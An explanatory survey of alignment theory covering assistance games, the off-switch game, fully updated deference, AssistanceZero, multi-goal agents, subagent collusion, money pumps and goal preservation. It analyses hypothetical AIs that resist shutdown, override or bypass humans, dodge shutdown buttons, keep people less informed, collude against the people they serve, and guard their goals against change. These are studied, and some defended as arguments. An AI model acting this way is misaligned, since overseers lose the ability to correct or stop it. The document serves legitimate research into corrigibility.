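An assistance game is a model in which a machine serves a human's objective that it does not know and must learn from the human's behaviour. One early version, from 2016, has the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The human and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Both try to maximise the expected total reward, counting later steps for less:

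J = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ)]

Suppose an assistant thinks someone is equally likely to want tea or coffee. If the person reaches for the teapot, tea becomes more likely, and the assistant can boil the kettle. It gains nothing by tricking the person into approving of coffee, because its reward depends on what the person really wants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with training on human ratings, where a model can score well by misleading its raters.

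Unlike an agent that maximises a fixed mixture, this assistant can learn which candidate is right, and it can often do better as a result.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U but the robot doesn't. The robot has three choices:

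1. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U.
2. It can announce its plan and wait. The human then either approves the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to U = +4 and a 40% probability to U = −4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore prefers to wait and leaves its off switch alone.

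Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

In the example, this is the smaller of 2.4 and 1.6. The robot gains 1.6 by waiting, which is the expected harm the human prevents.

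The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.4, and the robot would do better to act at once. For the same reason, it would do better to protect itself from a switch that lightning could trip.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, acting is worth 8p − 4 and waiting is worth 4p − 0.4.

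| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 2.40 | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| 0.90 | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.20 |
| 0.98 | 3.84 | 3.92 | 3.52 |

Once the robot is more than 90% confident, it trusts its own judgement more than the human's and overrides the human. This threshold is higher when a bad action would do more harm. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 4, the robot would not override the human until it was about 99.96% sure.

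Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a more realistic human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ measures how much the human's chance of approving an action changes with the action's value, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's interventions were random. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks to zero, leaving only the expected loss.

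A robot is sometimes right to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers should not simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result as a fine balance, because a robot with too much uncertainty would defer too often to be useful.

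The 2017 paper models an irrational human as someone who always picks the worse option, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unrealistic. They instead assume that people try to choose well but have limited cognitive abilities. Under this assumption, they find that a robot certain of people's values never prefers to defer. This result applies to any system that outputs a single best guess, as standard neural networks do. But uncertainty alone isn't enough to make a robot defer, as the robot with 98% confidence shows.

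### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky developed this concern into the problem of fully updated deference, in which a system that defers because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn.

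In his example, an AI has three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. The AI believes that humans know which one is right and would pursue it fairly well themselves. It starts out pursuing U₁, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ are equally likely. The scores in the table are illustrative.

| What the AI does | Score if U₂ is right | Score if U₃ is right | Expected score |
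|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pursuing U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches to U₂ | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Switches to U₃ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Pursues a compromise between U₂ and U₃ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shuts down and leaves the task to humans | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which is right, then pursues it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The AI would choose to shut down if it didn't have the last option, but because it does, it resists unless resisting and learning would lose it more than 3 points. Expecting to learn later is reason enough to stay switched on, so the AI can resist before it finishes learning.

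Designers might try to remove the last option by making the AI believe that it can't learn which function is right, but that would also remove its reason to heed a person reaching for the button. The AI defers only because it thinks human behaviour reflects the right function, which means that it could also learn the function by watching people.

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, replied that the example doesn't show what its supporters claim. In Yudkowsky's version, the humans' real utility function is not among the three candidates, so the AI starts with wrong beliefs. Vendrov argues that if the real function were one of the three, the AI in the table would be right that shutting down would leave the humans 3 points worse off by their own standards, and its resistance would do them no harm. If the AI is mistaken, its beliefs are at fault, and Vendrov thinks such errors would threaten almost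 any approach to alignment. He considers competition a more serious problem, because developers may select systems more for their ability to get things done than for the accuracy of their beliefs.

Paul Christiano agreed that uncertainty might help for a while but thought the objection identified a real limit. Developers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers value corrigibility because it might spare them from finding such a procedure. Uncertainty can't spare them from this if it keeps an agent open to correction only until the agent has finished learning. By Christiano's account, Russell accepts that the problem may be hard in the limit but hopes cognitive science can advance quickly enough to keep each generation of AI safe.

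A commenter on Yudkowsky's argument questioned the score for shutting down, because people would probably then build an improved AI to help them rather than work alone. If that raised the score from 7 to 9.5, resisting would gain the AI only half a point, and even a small risk in resisting could make shutdown the better choice, provided the AI trusted its successor.

Vendrov and Christiano disagree less than they first appear to. Both accept that the outcome depends on whether the AI's beliefs lead it to the right objective. Losing the off switch does little harm if they do, but people want an off switch mainly in case the AI's beliefs lead it to the wrong objective.

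### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the model contains an error. A robot must choose between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the risky option at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

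The faulty robot is just as uncertain about θ as the others, but the risky option looks better to it whatever θ is, so no instruction can change its choice. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if the human always gives the best instructions, the average over all the robots is −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown action and tests several ways of making the robot use it.

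| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the shutdown instruction | Negative |
| The robot must obey | Shuts down when told | At least 0.9 |
| The robot must obey but can avoid the place where the button works | Takes the detour | Negative |
| Shutting down earns a large reward | Shuts down, as do the robots without the error | 0 |
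| Shutting down earns what the robot would have got by continuing | Takes the detour only if it brings a small gain | Positive if the detour costs a little, negative if it pays a little |

The examples use a sign error, but Carey says that a trivial change to them would make a wrong prior cause the same problem. In the off-switch game, for instance, a robot that gives no probability to the action being harmful would value acting at 4. It would value waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time at 3.6, so it would not wait. Deference therefore requires realisability, as averaging over objectives does.

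Checking the model against human behaviour doesn't always reveal the error. Under one proposal, a robot obeys for a trial period and starts making its own decisions only if it could predict the human's choices accurately. Carey imagines a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the human choose that action every time, so it predicts the choice perfectly. After the trial, it always performs the bad version.

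Carey argues that an off switch should depend on as little as possible, in response to the view that such errors would defeat any approach. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, and a robot with no incentive to remove it, even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. Nayebi has a similar aim in ranking deference above the task. The detour in Carey's table shows why the module alone isn't enough.

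### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A correct model and a rational human still don't guarantee deference. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

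| Operating system | Value of running older code | Value of running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person doesn't know which type of code it has. The person's best strategy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. This averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. So an assistant that shares the person's goal exactly runs code without asking half the time.

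Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the assistant has observed, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person has observed. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person learns the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't reliably increase deference either. In some games, adding one more possible message changes the best assistant's behavior from always deferring to almost never deferring.

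Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that bypasses people may be dangerous even if it gives them a higher payoff, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything they care about, including their interest in staying in control. They also show that if the person doesn't take into account what the assistant's request implies, giving the person more information can lower the payoff, so an assistant could have an incentive to keep the person less informed.

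Their model assumes a one-round game in which asking doesn't reduce the payoff. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had already shown that the original result holds only if feedback has no such penalty. In the first example, where waiting is better by 1.6, a robot would act at once if asking reduced the payoff by more than 1.6. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise.

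*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. The agent must be able to control whether it shuts down, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know what the human has observed. The assistant in the file-deletion example doesn't meet the last condition because it doesn't know which operating system the person has.

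### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to the grid earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1.

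A standard learning algorithm, PPO, performed badly. Early in training, an assistant that knows nothing about the plan mostly places blocks in the wrong positions, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go, and uses a neural network with four outputs:

- The policy suggests promising actions.
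- The value estimates the future reward.
- The goal prediction gives a probability for each kind of block at each position.
- The human prediction gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible sequences of moves. At each step, it samples the person's next action from its prediction of their behaviour and calculates the expected reward by averaging over the possible plans. After each batch of games, training adjusts the goal prediction towards the real plans and the policy towards the actions that ranked highest in the search.

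The assistant needs a simulated person to practise with, and the choice of model for that person mattered. Models that assumed people act almost optimally built far too fast. One completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Models that only imitated people built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The best model combined imitation with planning and completed 26% in the same time.

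The table compares AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like current language models. The first three columns of results come from games with a simulated person, and the last comes from a study with real people.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
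| Trained to predict human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | – | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. The theory predicts this, since the person's action is evidence about the plan. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether the assistant would let people shut it down. Their experiment also avoids the kind of error that Carey describes, because the goal prediction can represent any arrangement of blocks, so the candidates always include the right plan.

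The assistant's incentives can change easily. In one attempt to improve PPO, they rewarded the assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself, which helped slightly. They warn that such an assistant could have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee that it finds the best strategy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what algorithms can guarantee when the human and the assistant play repeatedly. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward. Even with only 10 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of fixed strategies. Their algorithms still run efficiently and earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would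 have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

This guarantee concerns total reward, so it doesn't ensure that the assistant follows any particular instruction. It also requires that earlier rounds don't influence people's later preferences, and that the assistant sees the true reward after each round, whereas a real assistant usually sees only how people react.

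### When no action can redirect the robot

An assistant may fail to respond to correction simply because it interprets people too literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this in a model where a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each of them adds one more. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. "Corrigible" here means that the person can steer the robot towards either goal, and the model has no off switch.

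A literal robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Someone who wants both blocks at the side will always place one there. Someone who wants the mixed shape could start with either block, so the robot expects a side block half the time. If b is its initial probability for the side-only goal, seeing a side block raises this to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the result is 0.33, so the robot still gives the mixed shape a higher probability and puts its block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side. Both sequences produce the mixed shape, so someone who wants the side-only shape can't get it. This happens whenever b is below one third, even if the robot assumes the person is perfectly rational.

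The proposed robot assumes that people choose actions partly for what they communicate. Someone who wants the mixed shape loses nothing by starting with the top block, so starting with the side block clearly signals the other goal. The robot then identifies either goal after one action, provided it initially gave both a nonzero probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this strategy is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and people lose nothing by signalling. They tested it only in simulations of the block-building example.

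The person also has to follow the convention, knowingly or not. If someone who wants the mixed shape picks their first block at random, half the time they will place the side block first, and the new robot will confidently build the wrong shape. If 20% of people want the side-only shape and nobody knows the convention, the new robot fails 40% of the time and the literal robot 20%. But people can learn to signal to the new robot, whereas the literal robot gives them no way to get the side-only shape.

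## Would competing goals stay in balance while the agent acts?

An agent can usually work on only one goal at a time, so an objective that scores highest when its goals are balanced doesn't determine which goal the agent works on at each moment. The agent may fail to start, keep changing course, or spend all its time on one goal. If separate parts of the agent pursue separate goals, they may also reach an arrangement that serves those goals but harms people. All of this can happen even if the goals stay the same.

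### Muraven's proposal

Mark Muraven, a psychologist at the University at Albany, uses human self-control as a model and thinks that conflict between goals would make an autonomous system safer. In *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), he points out that people rarely pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else, and that we regard those who do as ill. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (Muraven, 2017) argues that an artificial agent should likewise have several independent, competing goals.

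A few permanent goals at the top of the hierarchy, such as competence, connection with others and avoiding harm, each produce more concrete goals below them. For example, someone who needs connection may decide to make a friend, and so texts a person they have just met. Each goal has a feedback loop that compares the present state with the desired one and acts to reduce the difference.

The agent selects one goal and suppresses the others. It favours goals that are valuable and likely to succeed, but habit, cues in its surroundings and the nearness of the result also affect the choice, and it gives losses more weight than gains. Muraven describes four events that make it switch:

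- It satisfies the goal, or at least an intermediate one such as passing a test.
- Something blocks the goal, or progress is too slow.
- A cue signals that a more important goal is now within reach.
- It tires of the goal.

Fatigue, the most unusual of these mechanisms, weakens the agent's suppression of its other goals over time, until one of them takes over. This happens even when the current activity is pleasant and going well. Muraven notes that people eventually stop working, playing video games or even using heroin, at least for a while. Lapses of self-control cause a lot of trouble, but he thinks they also prevent obsession.

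### Is there no single goal to misspecify?

Muraven argues that "there simply is not one goal to misspecify", and expects that a badly described goal will affect the whole system less when it is one of many. This is true of harm that builds up with effort. An agent that divides its time equally among five goals, one of them wrong, wastes a fifth of its time. But an agent can delete a company's records in a few seconds, long before the goal that led it to do so loses priority to the others.

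The balance also depends on a single rule for selecting goals, which designers can get wrong. Suppose the agent multiplies each goal's value by its chance of success and picks the highest result. If training inflates one goal's value more than tenfold, the agent will prefer a 10% chance of achieving that goal to certain success on any other. Only fatigue would then interrupt its pursuit of that goal, and Muraven allows an important goal to override fatigue for a time, so the inflated value would weaken that safeguard too.

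Muraven argues by analogy with people, who are an uneven model. He acknowledges that addiction and obsession are failures of human self-regulation, and mentions a dictator who jails opponents and persuades himself that this is good for society. The dictator is the more awkward case because his goals could be in balance. He may sleep well, see his friends and enjoy his hobbies, and still do enormous harm because of his power. Muraven says that a system built on human goals would be "innately aligned" with them, but his list of human motives includes dominance and gaining control.

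Muraven admits that an agent with competing goals would be less efficient, easily distracted and hard to verify. He also expects that removing or changing a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail. He counts this as protection against interference, but it would equally obstruct developers trying to fix a mistake.

Simulations support a narrower part of the idea. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* compared ordinary learning agents with agents made of several subagents, each responsible for one need. The agents had to keep a set of bodily variables at healthy levels, and the divided agents met their overall needs better. But the needs were correctly described, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a goal were badly described.

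### Paralysis, swinging and the unreachable goal

The simplest failure is paralysis, as in the story of the animal that starves between two equally attractive meals. An agent can escape it by choosing arbitrarily, if it then keeps to that choice. Muraven's design keeps the agent committed by suppressing its other goals.

An agent that doesn't stick with its chosen goal may swing between goals. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* describes an agent that tries to keep food and drink perfectly balanced at every moment. It runs back and forth between the two sources, hardly stopping at either, and collects too little of both.

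Suppose an agent's food and water sources are five turns' walk apart. The agent uses 1 unit of each every turn, and gains 4 units of food or water for each turn it spends at the matching source. If it always heads for whichever supply is lower, it leaves after a single turn. A switching threshold prevents this by keeping the agent at a source until that supply exceeds the other by a set amount.

| Switching threshold | Turns at each source per visit | Share of time spent eating or drinking | Units gained per unit used | Turns between drinking visits |
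|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 17% | 0.33 | 11 |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 1.00 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | 1.33 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 80% | 1.60 | 30 |

Without a threshold, the agent slowly starves while keeping its needs almost equal. With a threshold of 10 it breaks even, and with 20 it can build up reserves. But a threshold of 40 makes it go 30 turns without water, which would kill an agent that can store only 25 units. Thermostats use the same principle when they let a room cool slightly below the set temperature before restarting the heating. In Muraven's agent, suppression acts as the threshold, and fatigue lowers it the longer the agent stays.

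A threshold reduces what an agent loses by switching between goals, but it can't reconcile goals when pursuing one undoes the other. If one goal is to keep a room at 22 degrees and another is to keep it at 20, an agent that pursues them in turn will heat the room and then cool it. Muraven warns that such a system would seem to maintain balance while only wasting resources. The agent needs to judge its plans against both goals at once and settle on a temperature.

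A threshold also doesn't help when the agent can't reach a goal. If the water source dries up, water will always be the lower supply, so the agent waits beside the empty source until it starves. Such goals may be hard to recognise in advance. Pihlakas gives the example of an AI whose goal is to be completely certain that it is safe, and which might use the universe's resources to check. He proposes diminishing returns for safety checks too.

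When a goal is blocked, Muraven's agent would first look for another way to reach it and then turn to a different goal. It would give up its highest goals least readily. Fatigue would also eventually make it go and eat, though it might keep returning to the empty source. The hard part is setting the agent's patience. An agent that gives up quickly will drop difficult goals it could have achieved, possibly including a safety goal.

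### Would competing parts agree on a joint extreme?

Muraven suggests building each goal as an independent agent within one decision-making body. The agents might then cooperate against the people they serve. Yudkowsky has argued that anyone who doesn't know how to do something safely with one AI shouldn't imagine doing it safely with two. Paul Christiano disagreed in *On heterogeneous objectives*, partly because engineers already build systems this way. A self-driving car, for example, has separate components for vision, control and route planning, each optimised for something different.

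Christiano illustrates the worry with two agents that can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth +1 to the thief. If the other agent stops it, that agent gets +1 and the thief loses 2. The table shows what one agent gets on a day when both try to steal.

| | The other agent lets the theft happen | The other agent stops the theft |
|---|---|---|
| It lets the other steal | +1 | −2 |
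| It stops the other | +2 | −1 |

Stopping the other agent's theft adds 1 whatever the other agent does. Each agent should therefore expect to be stopped, so it seems that nobody will steal. But suppose each can make a binding commitment to stop the other's thefts if and only if the other stops its own. Both then steal every day and get +1 each, instead of the 0 they would get from honesty.

Repetition can replace the commitment. Suppose each agent lets the other steal until the other stops one of its thefts, and from then on stops every theft the other attempts. An agent that breaks this truce gets 2 that day and nothing afterwards. An agent that keeps it gets 1 every day, worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. The truce is worth keeping whenever γ is at least one half. At γ = 0.9, keeping it is worth 10 and breaking it is worth 2.

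Designers could forbid commitments and let the agents meet only once, but Christiano notes that the agents might still cooperate by reading each other's reasoning, sending signals through whatever they can observe, or simulating each other. If any of these remains possible, the two will probably pursue some compromise between their objectives. Their conflict then won't protect anything that both are willing to sacrifice, such as the cookies in the jar.

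### Why gradient descent may not produce collusion

Christiano doubts that ordinary training would lead to this result. In gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, the system responds to a situation, and the training algorithm calculates how small changes to the system would have altered its score in that situation. It then makes the change that helps most. The calculation doesn't account for how a change would have affected which situations arose.

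Suppose gradient descent trains one of the agents on its score for each attempted theft by the other. Over 1,000 attempts, an agent that always looks away scores 0 and one that always intervenes scores 1,000. This comparison holds the other agent's behaviour fixed, so it leaves out any retaliation that intervening might provoke in the real game.

For convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the best solution, a theorem limits how much worse the trained system can do than any fixed alternative would have done in the same situations. The shortfall must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If it is about the square root of that number, the agent can let only about 32 of the 1,000 thefts pass.

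The theorem covers systems trained to do well on each immediate decision. Christiano agrees that combining several agents with conflicting long-term goals is unwise, because they may well optimise some combination of those goals. An agent rewarded for its total score over a year of cookie thefts would have a reason to keep the truce. Training a large neural network is also not a convex problem, and Christiano accepts that it might produce a network containing a goal-directed agent that can collude. His argument is therefore stronger for simple components with short-term tasks than for powerful agents that plan ahead.

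He suggests several precautions for designers of systems with conflicting parts. They can split decisions into small pieces so that no part controls a long plan, train the parts on cases where they would otherwise collude, and give the parts almost exactly opposed goals. If one agent lost 1 point for every cookie the other stole, neither would gain from the truce.

### Money pumps

An outsider might also exploit an agent that leaves some options unranked by leading it through a series of trades that makes it worse off. Philosophers call this a money pump. Some AI researchers have concluded that any capable agent will avoid such losses by ranking all its options, and will therefore end up maximising a single utility function.

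*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, describes an agent that can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if one of them comes with a dollar less. If the agent owns the egg, it may swap it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, which leaves it with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

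The agent doesn't have to make both swaps. Gustafsson (2022) therefore argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a rational agent would refuse the first one, because it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg and might lead to something worse. But he then uses this caution to build a money pump that does force a loss. The agent again starts with the egg and knows it will get up to four offers.

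| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has the egg minus $1 | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It has the egg minus $2 | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It has the album | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | It has the album minus $1 | It keeps the egg |

The agent reasons backwards from offer 4, which it might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks ending with the album minus a dollar, so a cautious agent would take the album at offer 3. Offer 2 would then be a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album. The agent can't rank these, so it might take the egg minus $2. To avoid that risk, it accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar, although it could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

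In reply, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. If it has refused the album, it won't accept the album minus a dollar at offer 4, so it keeps the egg. This makes refusing the earlier offers safe, because the agent ends up with the egg or the album and never pays for either.

Gustafsson would object that the policy treats a sunk cost as a reason, since the album is no longer available at offer 4 and having refused it shouldn't matter. Thornley answers that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, because it only selects among options the agent hasn't ranked. This answer is enough for an AI designer, who can build in the policy whether or not a philosopher would call it rational.

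Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, and a thief unexpectedly steals the album. If someone then offers the agent the egg minus a dollar, the policy rules out both accepting and refusing, because either choice leaves the agent with something worse than the egg it gave up.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a more general rule. The agent compares whole plans, including what it would do after each chance event, and follows one that no other available plan beats. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when the agent is unsure what will happen.

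### Do unranked options stay unranked?

Avoiding money pumps may gradually give the agent a complete ranking. John Wentworth showed in *Why Subagents?* that consistent incomplete preferences are equivalent to a committee in which every member has a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the members would gain by giving up some vetoes.

In their example, two people share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it. John scores pepperoni at 3, mushroom at 2 and anchovy at 1, while David scores anchovy at 3, pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If both agree to drop these vetoes, John loses 1 point and David gains 2 from the first change, while David loses 1 and John gains 2 from the second. If the two changes happen equally often, each person gains a net 1 point from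 every pair.

If one change would happen more often than the other, the members can make the agreement partly random to even out the numbers. The result is a single ranking that puts pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agreement may fail if the members disagree about which offers are likely to come. It also assumes that the members judge each trade by its immediate result.

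Petersen's agent avoids such losses without a contract because it looks ahead. He argues that its preferences stay incomplete, using the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. If unforeseen options appear later, earlier choices may settle some of the mule's comparisons, and Petersen proves a limit on how many. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule just moves all the completion of preferences to the first step.

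Whichever side of this dispute is right, an agent can be safe from money pumps and still pursue one goal to the extreme. Suppose the earlier agent, with a budget of 10 for food and water, can't rank one against the other. It could then spend everything on food, and no other plan would beat that one, because every alternative provides less food. The agent may choose this plan arbitrarily and follow it consistently, without ever losing money to a trader.

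### Populations of agents with different goals

Some researchers would place the competing goals in separate AI systems. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that perfect alignment is impossible. Their proof rests on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They propose a population of AIs with different but partly overlapping goals, which they call agentic neurodivergence, so that no single system can dominate. The proof rules out a method that could verify alignment for every possible system, but engineers may still be able to verify a particular one.

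An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), gives the main reason to expect a larger population of agents to be safer. It states that if the agents are independent and their objectives are unrelated, the probability of all of them being harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. With five agents that each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, that probability is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one becomes harmful rises to 41%. The population is safer only if the other agents are able to stop the harmful one and choose to do so.

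The group tested how models influence one another in ten debates on ethical questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of the Earth. One set of debates used proprietary models, including ChatGPT and Claude, with a human expert who tried to provoke them. The other used open models, two of which had instructions to argue for contrary or extreme positions. The analysis covered 1,029 comments. The proprietary models expressed a narrow range of views and seldom changed their opinions. The open models expressed a wider range, and the two with special instructions changed the opinions of most of the others.

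Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret the variety among the open models as resilience. But their study measured what models wrote in debates, where no agent had the chance to stop another from doing harm. The comparison also changed the type of provocateur along with the type of model. The exponential argument requires a group's members to be independent, and they aren't if two agents can sway most of them. The paper also reports that the provocateurs pushed other models towards riskier positions on topics such as euthanasia, and concludes that open systems need more governance.

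Agents with different goals can also interfere with each other even when none of them is harmful, as when two agents heat and cool the same room to different target temperatures. Pihlakas expects that a population of homeostatic agents would need a hierarchy of authority to settle such conflicts, and audits that hold those at the top responsible for what the agents below them do.

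## Would the agent keep its objective if it could change itself?

An agent with one fixed objective usually has good reason to keep it. An agent whose objective is uncertain, incomplete or mild has less reason to, and may do better by its own standards if it changes its objective or builds a less restrained successor. A restraint that works at first may therefore disappear once the agent can rewrite its code, create other agents or influence how people update it.

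### Why most agents protect their goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal intact. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain why with an agent that makes paperclips and considers changing its goal to making thumbtacks. The agent can judge the change only by how many paperclips would result. It would make fewer paperclips if it wanted thumbtacks, so it decides against the change.

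The same logic applies to a balanced objective. The earlier agent has a budget of 10 and maximises 3√f + 2√w, where f is food and w is water. Its best plan scores 11.4. If it rewrote itself to care only about food, it would buy 10 units of food, which scores only 9.5 under its current objective. It therefore has a reason to keep that objective, and it would have the same reason even if the weights were mistaken.

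Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might change its utility function if it values having a particular kind of utility function, if its current one takes a lot of resources to store, or if it gains from how other agents respond to the change. When an agent tampers with its own paperclip counter, Miller and colleagues think its real goal was a high reading all along, so the tampering is not a fourth exception.

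*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* applies similar reasoning to the parts of a mind. Most parts of a changing mind don't last, so the ones that keep shaping its goals must do something to preserve themselves. A restraint that doesn't is at a disadvantage.

### Uncertain, incomplete and mild objectives

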